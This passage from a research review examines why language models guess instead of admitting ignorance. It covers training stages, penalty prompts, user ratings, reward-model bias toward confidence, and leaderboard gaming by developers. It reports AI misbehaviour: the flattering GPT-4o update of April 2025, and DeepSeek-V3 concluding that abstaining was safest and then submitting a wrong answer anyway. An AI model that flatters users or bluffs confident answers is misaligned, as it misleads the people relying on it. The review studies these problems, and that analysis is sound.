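| Model | Abstention after fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release | Overconfidence after fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
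|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 70% | 18 points | 26 points | 27 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 5% | 19 points | 25 points | 27 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 5% | 10 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 12% | 10% | 16 points | 25 points | 23 points |

Preference training produced the only large change in the abstention rate, a rise of 22 percentage points in Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning changed the rate by no more than 2 points in any of the three model families that used it. Becker and colleagues' biography test showed a similar pattern for Olmo 3.

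The flat result for Olmo 3 depends on what counts as an abstention. Moon's main figures come from another language model, which judged whether each reply attempted an answer. A stricter count included only replies whose first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure". By that count, Olmo 3's abstention rate rose from 36% to 73% with preference training, then fell to 62% with reinforcement learning. About half of the fall came from replies that expressed doubt and then answered anyway. The final model also hit the length limit more often, and the judging model counted some of its unfinished replies as abstentions. Reinforcement learning may therefore have reduced Olmo 3's abstention somewhat, but by much less than preference training had increased it.

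Overconfidence did increase at every stage in the three families that used reinforcement learning. Preference training had the larger effect here too, adding 6 to 14 points, compared with 1 to 3 from reinforcement learning. The reward model or human choices used in preference training may favour confident answers.

These results do not refute the mechanism, because most of the models rarely abstained to begin with. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 abstained on at most 6% of questions before reinforcement learning, so their rates could not fall much. Olmo 3 is a better test, but a model that abstains on obscure trivia may rarely do so on the mathematics and other checkable tasks used in reinforcement learning. Training would then have few abstentions to discourage and would leave the habit mostly intact. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, invited the model to say "I don't know" on every question, which would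 have given training many more abstentions to discourage.

Moon also tested two other versions of Olmo 3, including Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. On 100 of the questions, Think abstained 35% of the time under the 75% rule, compared with 69% for the ordinary version. About half of Think's abstentions were replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer, so the real gap is probably wider. The gap fits the view that training for reasoning weakens abstention, but Think and the ordinary version also had different fine-tuning data.

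The other version, RL-Zero General, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The main grader counted 20% of its replies as abstentions and the stricter rule counted 1%, a discrepancy that Moon could not resolve.

### Telling models the penalty

If training has taught models to guess, telling them that errors will be penalised may not stop them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested this on 11 models that were at or near the frontier in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The models answered problems from GSM8K, medical exam questions from MedQA and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The prompt instructed the model to maximise its expected score, with 0 points for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt mentioned no penalty.

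On GSM8K the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On the 1,273 MedQA questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that got 6% of the questions wrong would average about -5 points per question, while one that always abstained would score 0.

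In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a GSM8K problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply given the penalty, then submitted a wrong answer.

On GPQA, however, GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions without a penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These questions were much harder, with accuracy between 24% and 74%, which may have made it easier for the models to detect their own uncertainty.

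Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt cannot override training that has rewarded giving any answer over abstaining. Their experiments support the idea that rewards shape abstention. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on hard mathematics problems. The copy trained without an error penalty abstained on 0.08% of test problems, compared with 6% for a copy that lost 1 point per error and 34% for one that lost 10.

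The test of the 11 finished models is weaker evidence about the cause. Mohamadi and colleagues had no earlier versions of the models for comparison, and they acknowledge that the reward functions of frontier reasoning models are undocumented. The 11 also included models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not reason at length before answering. These models never abstained on MedQA either, so training for reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

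### Why the small models abstained so often

In Moon's study too, the stakes had little effect on abstention, but the prompt's wording had a large one. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention across the 12 small models from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

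The gap in overall abstention has several likely causes. Moon's small models were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer, while Mohamadi's models got 85% to 96% of GSM8K right without a penalty, and the GPQA results suggest that harder questions prompt more abstention. The prompts also differed, because Mohamadi and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, which tends to produce a definite answer, whereas Moon's extra line left no room for reasoning. When Moon instead stated the rule as a penalty of 3 points per error, with 0 for "I don't know", abstention averaged 24%. That wording is much closer to the one the 11 models were given, and it removes most of the gap.

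Moon's comparison of training stages also casts doubt on the claim that reinforcement learning made models insensitive to penalties. In a separate test, the prompt gave the model a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold for answering, so the model only had to compare two numbers. On a scale from 0 (the threshold has no effect) to 1 (the model follows it exactly), the four models averaged about 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.05 in their final versions. The threshold therefore had almost no effect even before reinforcement learning began, and later training made the models slightly more responsive to it.

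### From small open models to frontier training

The incentive to guess applies to models of any size, but how much abstention a model loses depends on how often it abstains during training, what other tasks it trains on and how long training lasts. Small experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model would lose. Shi and colleagues trained for 200 steps on mathematics alone, and Yaldiz and colleagues used 500 examples. Frontier developers train for much longer on a far wider range of tasks. The longer training could reduce abstention further, but the wider range could include many tasks that reward it.

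The results do not reliably carry over even from one small model to another. On the same set of mathematics problems, the 10% mixture of unanswerable problems raised refusals to 81% in Qwen2.5-7B but only to 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. The smaller model did not decline most unanswerable questions until the mixture reached 30%. Moon found that in three model families, larger models followed the threshold more closely when the prompt supplied the probability. At the 75% threshold, one of these larger models, OLMo 2 32B, scored better than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 small models did.

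Frontier models also seem to respond more to stated rules than Moon's small models do. Moon reports that all four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. At the 75% threshold they lost 0.05 to 0.31 points per question, while the final versions of Moon's four small models lost 0.36 to 2.47 on a similar set. The comparison is rough, because the question sets and graders differed and the frontier models knew far more of the answers.

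OpenAI's small reasoning models show how much the details of training can matter. OpenAI trained both o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini with reinforcement learning, but only gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains often on SimpleQA, so reinforcement learning does not have to eliminate abstention in a commercial model. OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained the two models to show whether the rewards or the training data made the difference.

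## The case that users and product feedback matter more

A company that sells a chatbot has a reason to reward the answers its customers like, whether or not those answers do well on benchmarks. If people dislike hearing "I don't know", a developer who follows ratings, retention or sales will train the model not to say it, even if every leaderboard starts to penalise errors.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made this argument in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay published in The Conversation in September 2025. He accepts that error penalties could reduce hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but expects that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to 30% of queries. In an air-quality monitoring project in Salt Lake City, he had seen people engage less with displays that flagged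 uncertain readings than with displays that showed confident ones, even when the confident readings later proved wrong.

Xing also argues that measuring uncertainty is expensive. A model has to evaluate several possible answers and estimate its confidence in them, and the expense adds up for a service that handles millions of queries a day. Having the model ask clarifying questions would cost even more, and the company would be spending this money on a product that its users liked less.

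The 30% figure is doubtful. Xing takes it from the preprint's analysis of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn. People also ask chatbots for drafts, code and explanations, so the share of real queries that call for abstention could be much smaller. The amount of extra computing depends on the method. The two-answer method in the *Nature* experiment requires a lot, but a model that has learned to abstain in post-training, as gpt-5-thinking-mini has, needs no second attempt.

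The remaining claim, about users, combines whether they like a reply, whether they trust the system, and whether they keep using it. A person can dislike a reply and still trust the system, or distrust the system and keep using it.

### Liking an answer, trusting it and coming back

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared people's reactions to correct answers, false answers and abstentions. They had 599 US adults each rate 18 replies to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system abstained on zero, two or four questions, depending on the participant's group, and half of its remaining replies were correct and half were false.

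In every group that saw abstentions, participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. On a five-point scale, the results imply average satisfaction of roughly 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.4 for abstentions. If an abstention counts as 0 and a correct answer as 1, a false answer scores about two-thirds, whereas binary grading gives false answers and abstentions the same score. A model trained to maximise these ratings would do better by guessing than by abstaining, even when the guess was certain to be wrong.

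However, the participants had nothing at stake and rated each reply without being told whether it was true. When the system abstained only twice, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, the improvement was not statistically significant.

After the 18 replies, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The combined score, however, did not differ significantly between systems that never abstained and systems that did. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the system that always answered higher, by 0.41 points out of 5. This counts against Xing's prediction, although a session of about 17 minutes cannot show who would have cancelled a subscription.

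Hedged answers, which express doubt but still give an answer, show the difference between trust and use more clearly. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right half the time. In one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

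| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Desire to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate and barely changed how trustworthy they thought the system was, but reduced their desire to use it. A product team that measured only that desire would remove a feature that was helping its users. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had no significant effect on any of the four measures. A developer might therefore avoid much of the commercial cost by changing the wording.

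People also seem to forgive excessive caution more readily than false confidence, at least when they learn the right answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI helper. Relying on the helper gained a point if it was right and lost one if it was wrong, while choosing to look up the answer scored 0. In the first 20 rounds, the helper was confidently wrong five times for one group and needlessly hedged five correct answers for another. In the remaining 30 rounds, its hedges matched its accuracy for both groups. The group that had seen false confidence made the right choice in 86% of those later rounds, compared with 98% for the group that had seen needless hedging.

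Each group had only 25 people, and real users seldom get immediate feedback on every answer. In a separate test without feedback, participants relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on statements that claimed certainty. They chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers. A confident guess can therefore gain users' trust when nobody checks whether it is correct.

None of these experiments measured whether people came back. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, got closer by using logs of real conversations with 15 models. A model may refuse a prompt but answer a nearly identical one, because its replies are partly random. Kireyev compared such cases, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompt, to estimate how a refusal affected the user's chance of sending another message.

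Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and conversation pool. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. But the analysis covered only prompts that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals were probably about safety. Another message is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, since a satisfied user may have no reason to write again. In one case refusals appeared to increase further messages, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the refused request.

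### From users' preferences to training

The comparisons used in preference training can teach a model to favour confident replies. Zhou and colleagues examined four public sets of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts that judges rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the judges favoured plain statements over both. The trivia players had treated plain statements as confident even without expressions of certainty.

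The bias in the data was small, but the reward model trained on it penalised doubt heavily. Zhou and colleagues gave the model openings such as "I think it's" in reply to a question about a capital city. On average, it scored plain statements at 4.03, expressions of certainty at 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty at −1.86. The replies contained no answer, so the differences in score came only from the phrasing.

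Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence could outweigh the quality of an answer. They took a benchmark of paired replies, one labelled better than the other, and added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each reply. They then checked which reply was preferred by ArmoRM, a reward model, and by Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model whose training allows it to serve as a reward model.

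| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better reply preferred, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Better reply preferred when it stated low confidence and the worse reply stated high confidence | 41% | 64% |
| High confidence preferred over low, same good reply | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence preferred over low, same poor reply | 87% | 59% |

A few characters claiming high confidence were often enough to make ArmoRM score a worse reply above a better one. Tulu 2 DPO had the same bias but still usually scored the better reply higher. Leng and colleagues also found that models gave higher confidence scores after preference training, as one would expect if training had passed on this bias.

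Developers can correct much of the overconfidence that comes from training on human preferences without collecting new human judgments. In one study, researchers fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones, then used it to train Llama 3 8B. Compared with standard training, calibration error on GSM8K fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73 points, while the model performed about as well on two automated tests of chat quality.

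A bias towards confidence scores does not necessarily lead to a bias against abstention. In Moon's tests, preference training made Olmo 3 7B abstain more often even as it became more overconfident. A company can instruct paid judges to favour an honest "I don't know" over an invented answer, but it cannot instruct the millions of users who give a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which those buttons influenced training. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened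 the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, comparing versions of the model on live traffic, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update based on the users' response. It later called that decision wrong. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

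Flattery, or telling users what they want to hear about themselves or their plans, is different from guessing, and OpenAI did not report that the updated model abstained less or made more factual errors. But the case does show that ratings from ordinary users reached the reward used to train a major commercial model, and that OpenAI gave favourable user tests more weight than its own testers' doubts. OpenAI's account of the decision does not mention a public leaderboard.

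The same mechanism could suppress abstention if users were more likely to give a thumbs-down to "I don't know" than to a wrong answer. Satisfaction ratings collected by Nahar and colleagues suggest they might be, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its ratings by type of reply.

The withdrawal also shows that user ratings don't fully explain OpenAI's choices. OpenAI withdrew the version within days of releasing it, even though it had tested well with users. It also committed to treating hallucination and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Until then it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress.

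### How Arena voters treat abstention

Arena's votes are public, so outsiders can study how people react when a model declines to answer. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from the site, each with one prompt and two replies. He trained a classifier to sort the replies into five types. These include technical refusals, where the model declines because it lacks the information or ability to answer, and technical disclaimers, where it mentions such a limit and then attempts an answer.

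| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Excluding ties, technical refusals, in which a model said it couldn't answer, won about 26% of their comparisons, while ordinary answers won about 52%. When a technical refusal faced an ordinary answer, it won only 13% of the time, with ties included in the total. Voters still responded better to technical refusals than to refusals on ethical grounds.

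These figures come closer than any others to measuring how abstention affects votes, but they do not isolate that effect. The technical category includes replies such as "I do not have access to real time data", which reflect a missing tool rather than uncertainty about a fact. The prompts that led to refusals also differed from the rest, and weaker models may have both refused more often and written worse answers in general. Pasch did not check whether the rival answer was true, so his results cannot show how often voters preferred a false answer to an honest abstention.

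An experiment could settle the question by showing voters the same prompt and rival answer, varying only whether the other model guessed or abstained, and recording whether each guess was right. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled how refusals affect users' choices between models on the same site, but they studied refusals that stem from content policies. Kireyev's later method might be easier to adapt because it works for any feature that varies between replies to the same prompt. He gives hedging as one example.

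Even if abstaining caused the whole gap in Pasch's figures, it would barely change a model's overall win rate. A model that made technical refusals on 3.2% of prompts, and won 16% of those comparisons instead of 36%, would lose about 0.6 percentage points. That might matter to a developer tuning a model for Arena, where leading models can have similar scores, but better writing or code on the other 97% of prompts could easily make up for it.

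A model that abstains often can still do well in Arena's votes. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Opus models led Arena's text ranking on 27 April 2026, while GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, was seventh. On AA-Omniscience, when Claude Opus 4.7 didn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 36% of the time and otherwise abstained or gave a partly correct one. GPT-5.5's rate of wrong answers in such cases, which the benchmark calls the hallucination rate, was 86%.

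Voters may have preferred Opus for its style or its help with other tasks rather than for its caution, since the 6,000 expert-level questions in AA-Omniscience are very different from a typical Arena prompt. But the comparison does rule out the strongest version of the commercial argument, that users will turn against any model that readily admits ignorance.

### Customers who notice errors

Product feedback can also push a developer towards abstention. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and its work on GPT-5.5 Instant used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. But users can only report errors they notice, and they are more likely to notice code that fails to run than an invented date of birth. This feedback should therefore discourage guessing most where users can check the result, and least on the obscure facts that models are most likely to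 invent.

Xing limits his argument to consumer products. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or financial trading, he expects customers to accept the cost of a system that measures its own uncertainty. He thinks consumer applications still determine the priorities of AI development, but he offers no sales figures for either market. If professional customers account for enough of a developer's revenue, commercial incentives could favor abstention, since one false citation in a legal brief may cost a law firm more than many unanswered questions.

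Models sold to broadly similar users also differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, Google's Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions and Anthropic's Claude models on 36% to 48.5%. OpenAI's models ranged from 0.2% or less for two GPT-5.6 models to 63% for a model listed as ChatGPT Astra.

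A general dislike of "I don't know" cannot explain a 63-point gap between models from the same company, just as equal leaderboard pressure could not explain the gaps among the GPT-5 models. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the models know. But the 63% abstention rate was on questions that included the right answer, so OpenAI released a model that often withheld an answer it could have chosen, and users' ratings of such replies, whatever they were, did not stop the release.

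## Whether developers train models to climb rankings

A developer that wants to climb a leaderboard might train a model differently, release a different version of it, or publicise whichever scores look best. Publicising the best scores misleads people who read the rankings, but this doesn't change the model users get, so it cannot make that model guess more.

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these has happened. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers publish no figures on how far their training data overlap with the tests, and that nobody else can measure the overlap without the data. A rise in the rankings is weak evidence too, because part of it may be luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores.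 The highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one, and the paper estimates that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Better evidence comes from developers' own documents and statements, and from experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Meta's Arena version of Llama 4

Meta provides the clearest case of a developer training a model for a ranking. When it released the open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version" of the model. The downloadable version was a different model. Arena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and Arena's statement on his blog.

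Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these contests the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta explained that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

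Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of Arena (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). He said the released version had no such tuning and stood at number 35. He also said that optimising too much for rankings of this kind had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most use or the best feedback from users. Zuckerberg had a motive to excuse the released version's poor rank, but he gained little by admitting that Meta had optimised for rankings in the past, which makes the admission more credible.

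In a Financial Times interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun called the published Llama 4 results "fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving Meta after more than a decade, was about to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI work in general, so he was not a neutral witness. By his account, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved over the results and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

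Meta therefore trained a model to climb a ranking. If Zuckerberg is right about the released version, people who downloaded Maverick got a model without that training, so for them it changed only the score that Meta advertised. His remark about being led astray suggests that rankings had influenced other Meta models, but he did not say which ones or how.

### What open recipes show

Developers who publish their training recipes describe using benchmark scores routinely to make training choices. The Olmo 3 team at the Allen Institute for AI, for example, chose fine-tuning data and checkpoints largely by scores on a suite of mostly public benchmarks.

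The institute's 2024 technical report on Tülu 3 describes a safeguard against relying too heavily on particular tests. The team used one group of benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and the factual test PopQA, to guide development. It kept a second group, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, for checking the finished recipe. Results on the second group would have shown if a recipe had improved only on the tests that guided it.

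Holding out some benchmarks protects against learning the quirks of particular questions, but it does not help when all the benchmarks share a scoring rule. The factual tests in both groups gave no credit for declining to answer, so a recipe that encouraged guessing could have raised scores on the unseen tests as well.

Larger companies have used benchmark scores in similar ways. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that Google and Meta chose the pretraining data mixtures for the Gemma models and Llama 3, respectively, by comparing benchmark results in extensive trials.

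These documents leave little doubt that benchmark scores affect both training and checkpoint selection. They are weaker evidence that rankings do, because a team might use the same benchmarks for convenience even if nobody published a leaderboard.

### Training for the format of a test

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to the training data or rewriting ordinary text as questions and answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and do not regard it as cheating. They asked how much of the apparent progress in language models it explains.

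They compared 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not chat training, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that time, developers began to describe in technical reports practices such as including examples of instructions and responses in pretraining (Qwen and Olmo 1.7) and rewriting some of the data to resemble question answering (StableLM 2).

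The researchers first estimated how far the newer models outscored the older ones at the same amount of pretraining compute. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and measured the gap again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for one set of tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems for the other.

| Test | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal task training |
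|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| ARC and HellaSwag, original format | Not significant | – |

None of the leads that remained after equal training was statistically significant. The researchers also recreated the original leads by fine-tuning older models on the task data. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies without the fine-tuning.

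The results for ARC and HellaSwag help to explain the MMLU result. In the original format of these two tests, the tester does not show the model a list of options, but takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, even when the researchers converted MMLU to it. This suggests that the newer models had become better at choosing from a list, and had not memorised the test questions or learned many more facts.

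The study is strong evidence that developers' knowledge of benchmarks affected training, but weaker evidence that they were trying to climb a ranking. All four tests were on Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the original format for ARC and HellaSwag. A developer who wanted to rank high there had reason to improve on all four, yet the newer models led only on MMLU and GSM8K. Developers may have concentrated on those two because they were the most influential tests of the period. Or developers may have wanted models that were better at answering questions and solving problems, which users also want.

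The main comparison also concerns pretraining, while most decisions about abstention come later. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of post-training. On reasoning benchmarks, fine-tuned models beat their base models by an average of 27%, but the gap almost vanished once the researchers controlled for familiarity with the task. Some of the gain from learning from a stronger model remained, so fine-tuning had taught models more than the format.

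Training a model for a test format also takes little effort. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On the 24 tasks of BBH, using Open LLM Leaderboard results for 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the ranking averages scores and 22 if it counts how often a model beats each rival. The calculation assumes that training on one task doesn't affect performance on the others. In the test-task study, however, fine-tuning on a single collection of multiple-choice questions removed the gaps on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, so a developer might need much less effort than the calculation implies. These results concern what developers could achieve and don't show how many have tried.

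Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, thinks something similar happens in reinforcement learning. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that companies have teams that keep producing new training tasks, and that these teams "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good results on release day. He thought they did this inadvertently, and suggested it as a possible reason models do better on tests than in real work.

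If Sutskever is right, evaluations affect the stage of training in which binary rewards are common. But he was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies, and he offered this as one of two possible explanations. He also spoke of evaluations in general, which include tests that no public leaderboard uses.

### Private tests on Arena

Arena is harder to prepare for than a fixed benchmark because its users write their own prompts. But a developer can enter several unreleased versions of a model and see which one does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 such versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, Meta's total was 43. The lead authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

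"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that a developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score will rank too high. It gives inconsistent estimates of the gain: about 100 points from testing 10 versions in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. Arena replied that the gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it expects the gain to disappear as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of contests, ignoring ties, and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

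Most of the disagreement is over how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 versions averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies 65, and Arena's 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, also objects that the paper's result depends entirely on the variance its authors chose. The note's own simulation used identical submissions, whose scores differ only by luck, whereas real candidates also differ in quality and style.

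Singh and colleagues tried both cases on Arena. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margins of error of about 20 points each. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well on Cohere's internal measures, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. These margins of error also overlap slightly, so part of the 38-point difference may be luck, but a difference that large might well have led a developer to choose the higher-scoring version.

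Which version of a model a developer releases matters more to users than whether its published rating is a few points too high. Arena says it publishes scores only for publicly available models. If developers follow that rule and release the top-scoring version, Arena's voters have helped choose the model that everyone gets. Arena does not dispute this, and says in its reply that helping developers identify their best models is good and that any developer may test as many versions as Arena has room for. Willison was disappointed that an earlier response from Arena did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and keep only the best.

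Singh and colleagues could see the unreleased versions, but not their final scores or what the developers did with the results. Their count of these versions is therefore evidence that Meta and Google used Arena while preparing releases, which makes it likely that the results affected their choice of checkpoint. Singh and colleagues add that developers usually finish with several candidates that are good at different things, and that a clear lead on a ranking like Arena can decide which one they release. They build models at Cohere, so they are in a position to know, but they don't name a release that a ranking decided.

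Arena can also influence training directly, because developers receive the prompts that its users send to their models. To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

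| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than human votes, so the result does not establish a gain on Arena. Singh and colleagues answer this in part by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's rankings. But the developers of the models in that comparison were not all training for this one test, and the correlation might weaken if they were. The experiment does show that Arena data can change a model considerably. The researchers consider it likely that Google or OpenAI trained on the data they received, but could not observe this.

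Training for Arena could also reward bluffing if voters do not check facts. Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. In one example it chose, the winning answer included a made-up line from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting votes from unpaid users.

### Decisions made on other grounds

Developers consider more than rankings. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's benchmark was now the value people got from its assistant, Meta AI, judged by what they reported and how they behaved. He said that public tests often measure things ordinary users do not do. He also cared more about speed than about the extra intelligence of a model that reasons for half a minute, and most test-score rankings do not measure speed. He cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Meta's competitor Anthropic, as a great model that was far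 from the top of Arena.

Business customers have a similar reason not to rely on rankings alone. A law firm or a bank can try several models on its own documents before it buys, and it will notice failures that public tests don't record. A developer that depends on such customers has to do well on tests it cannot see in advance. But these private tests may still favour guessing if customers score them by accuracy alone.

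Safety concerns can take priority over rankings. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally.

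The following month, OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. By not releasing the model, the company gave up a chance to rank higher.

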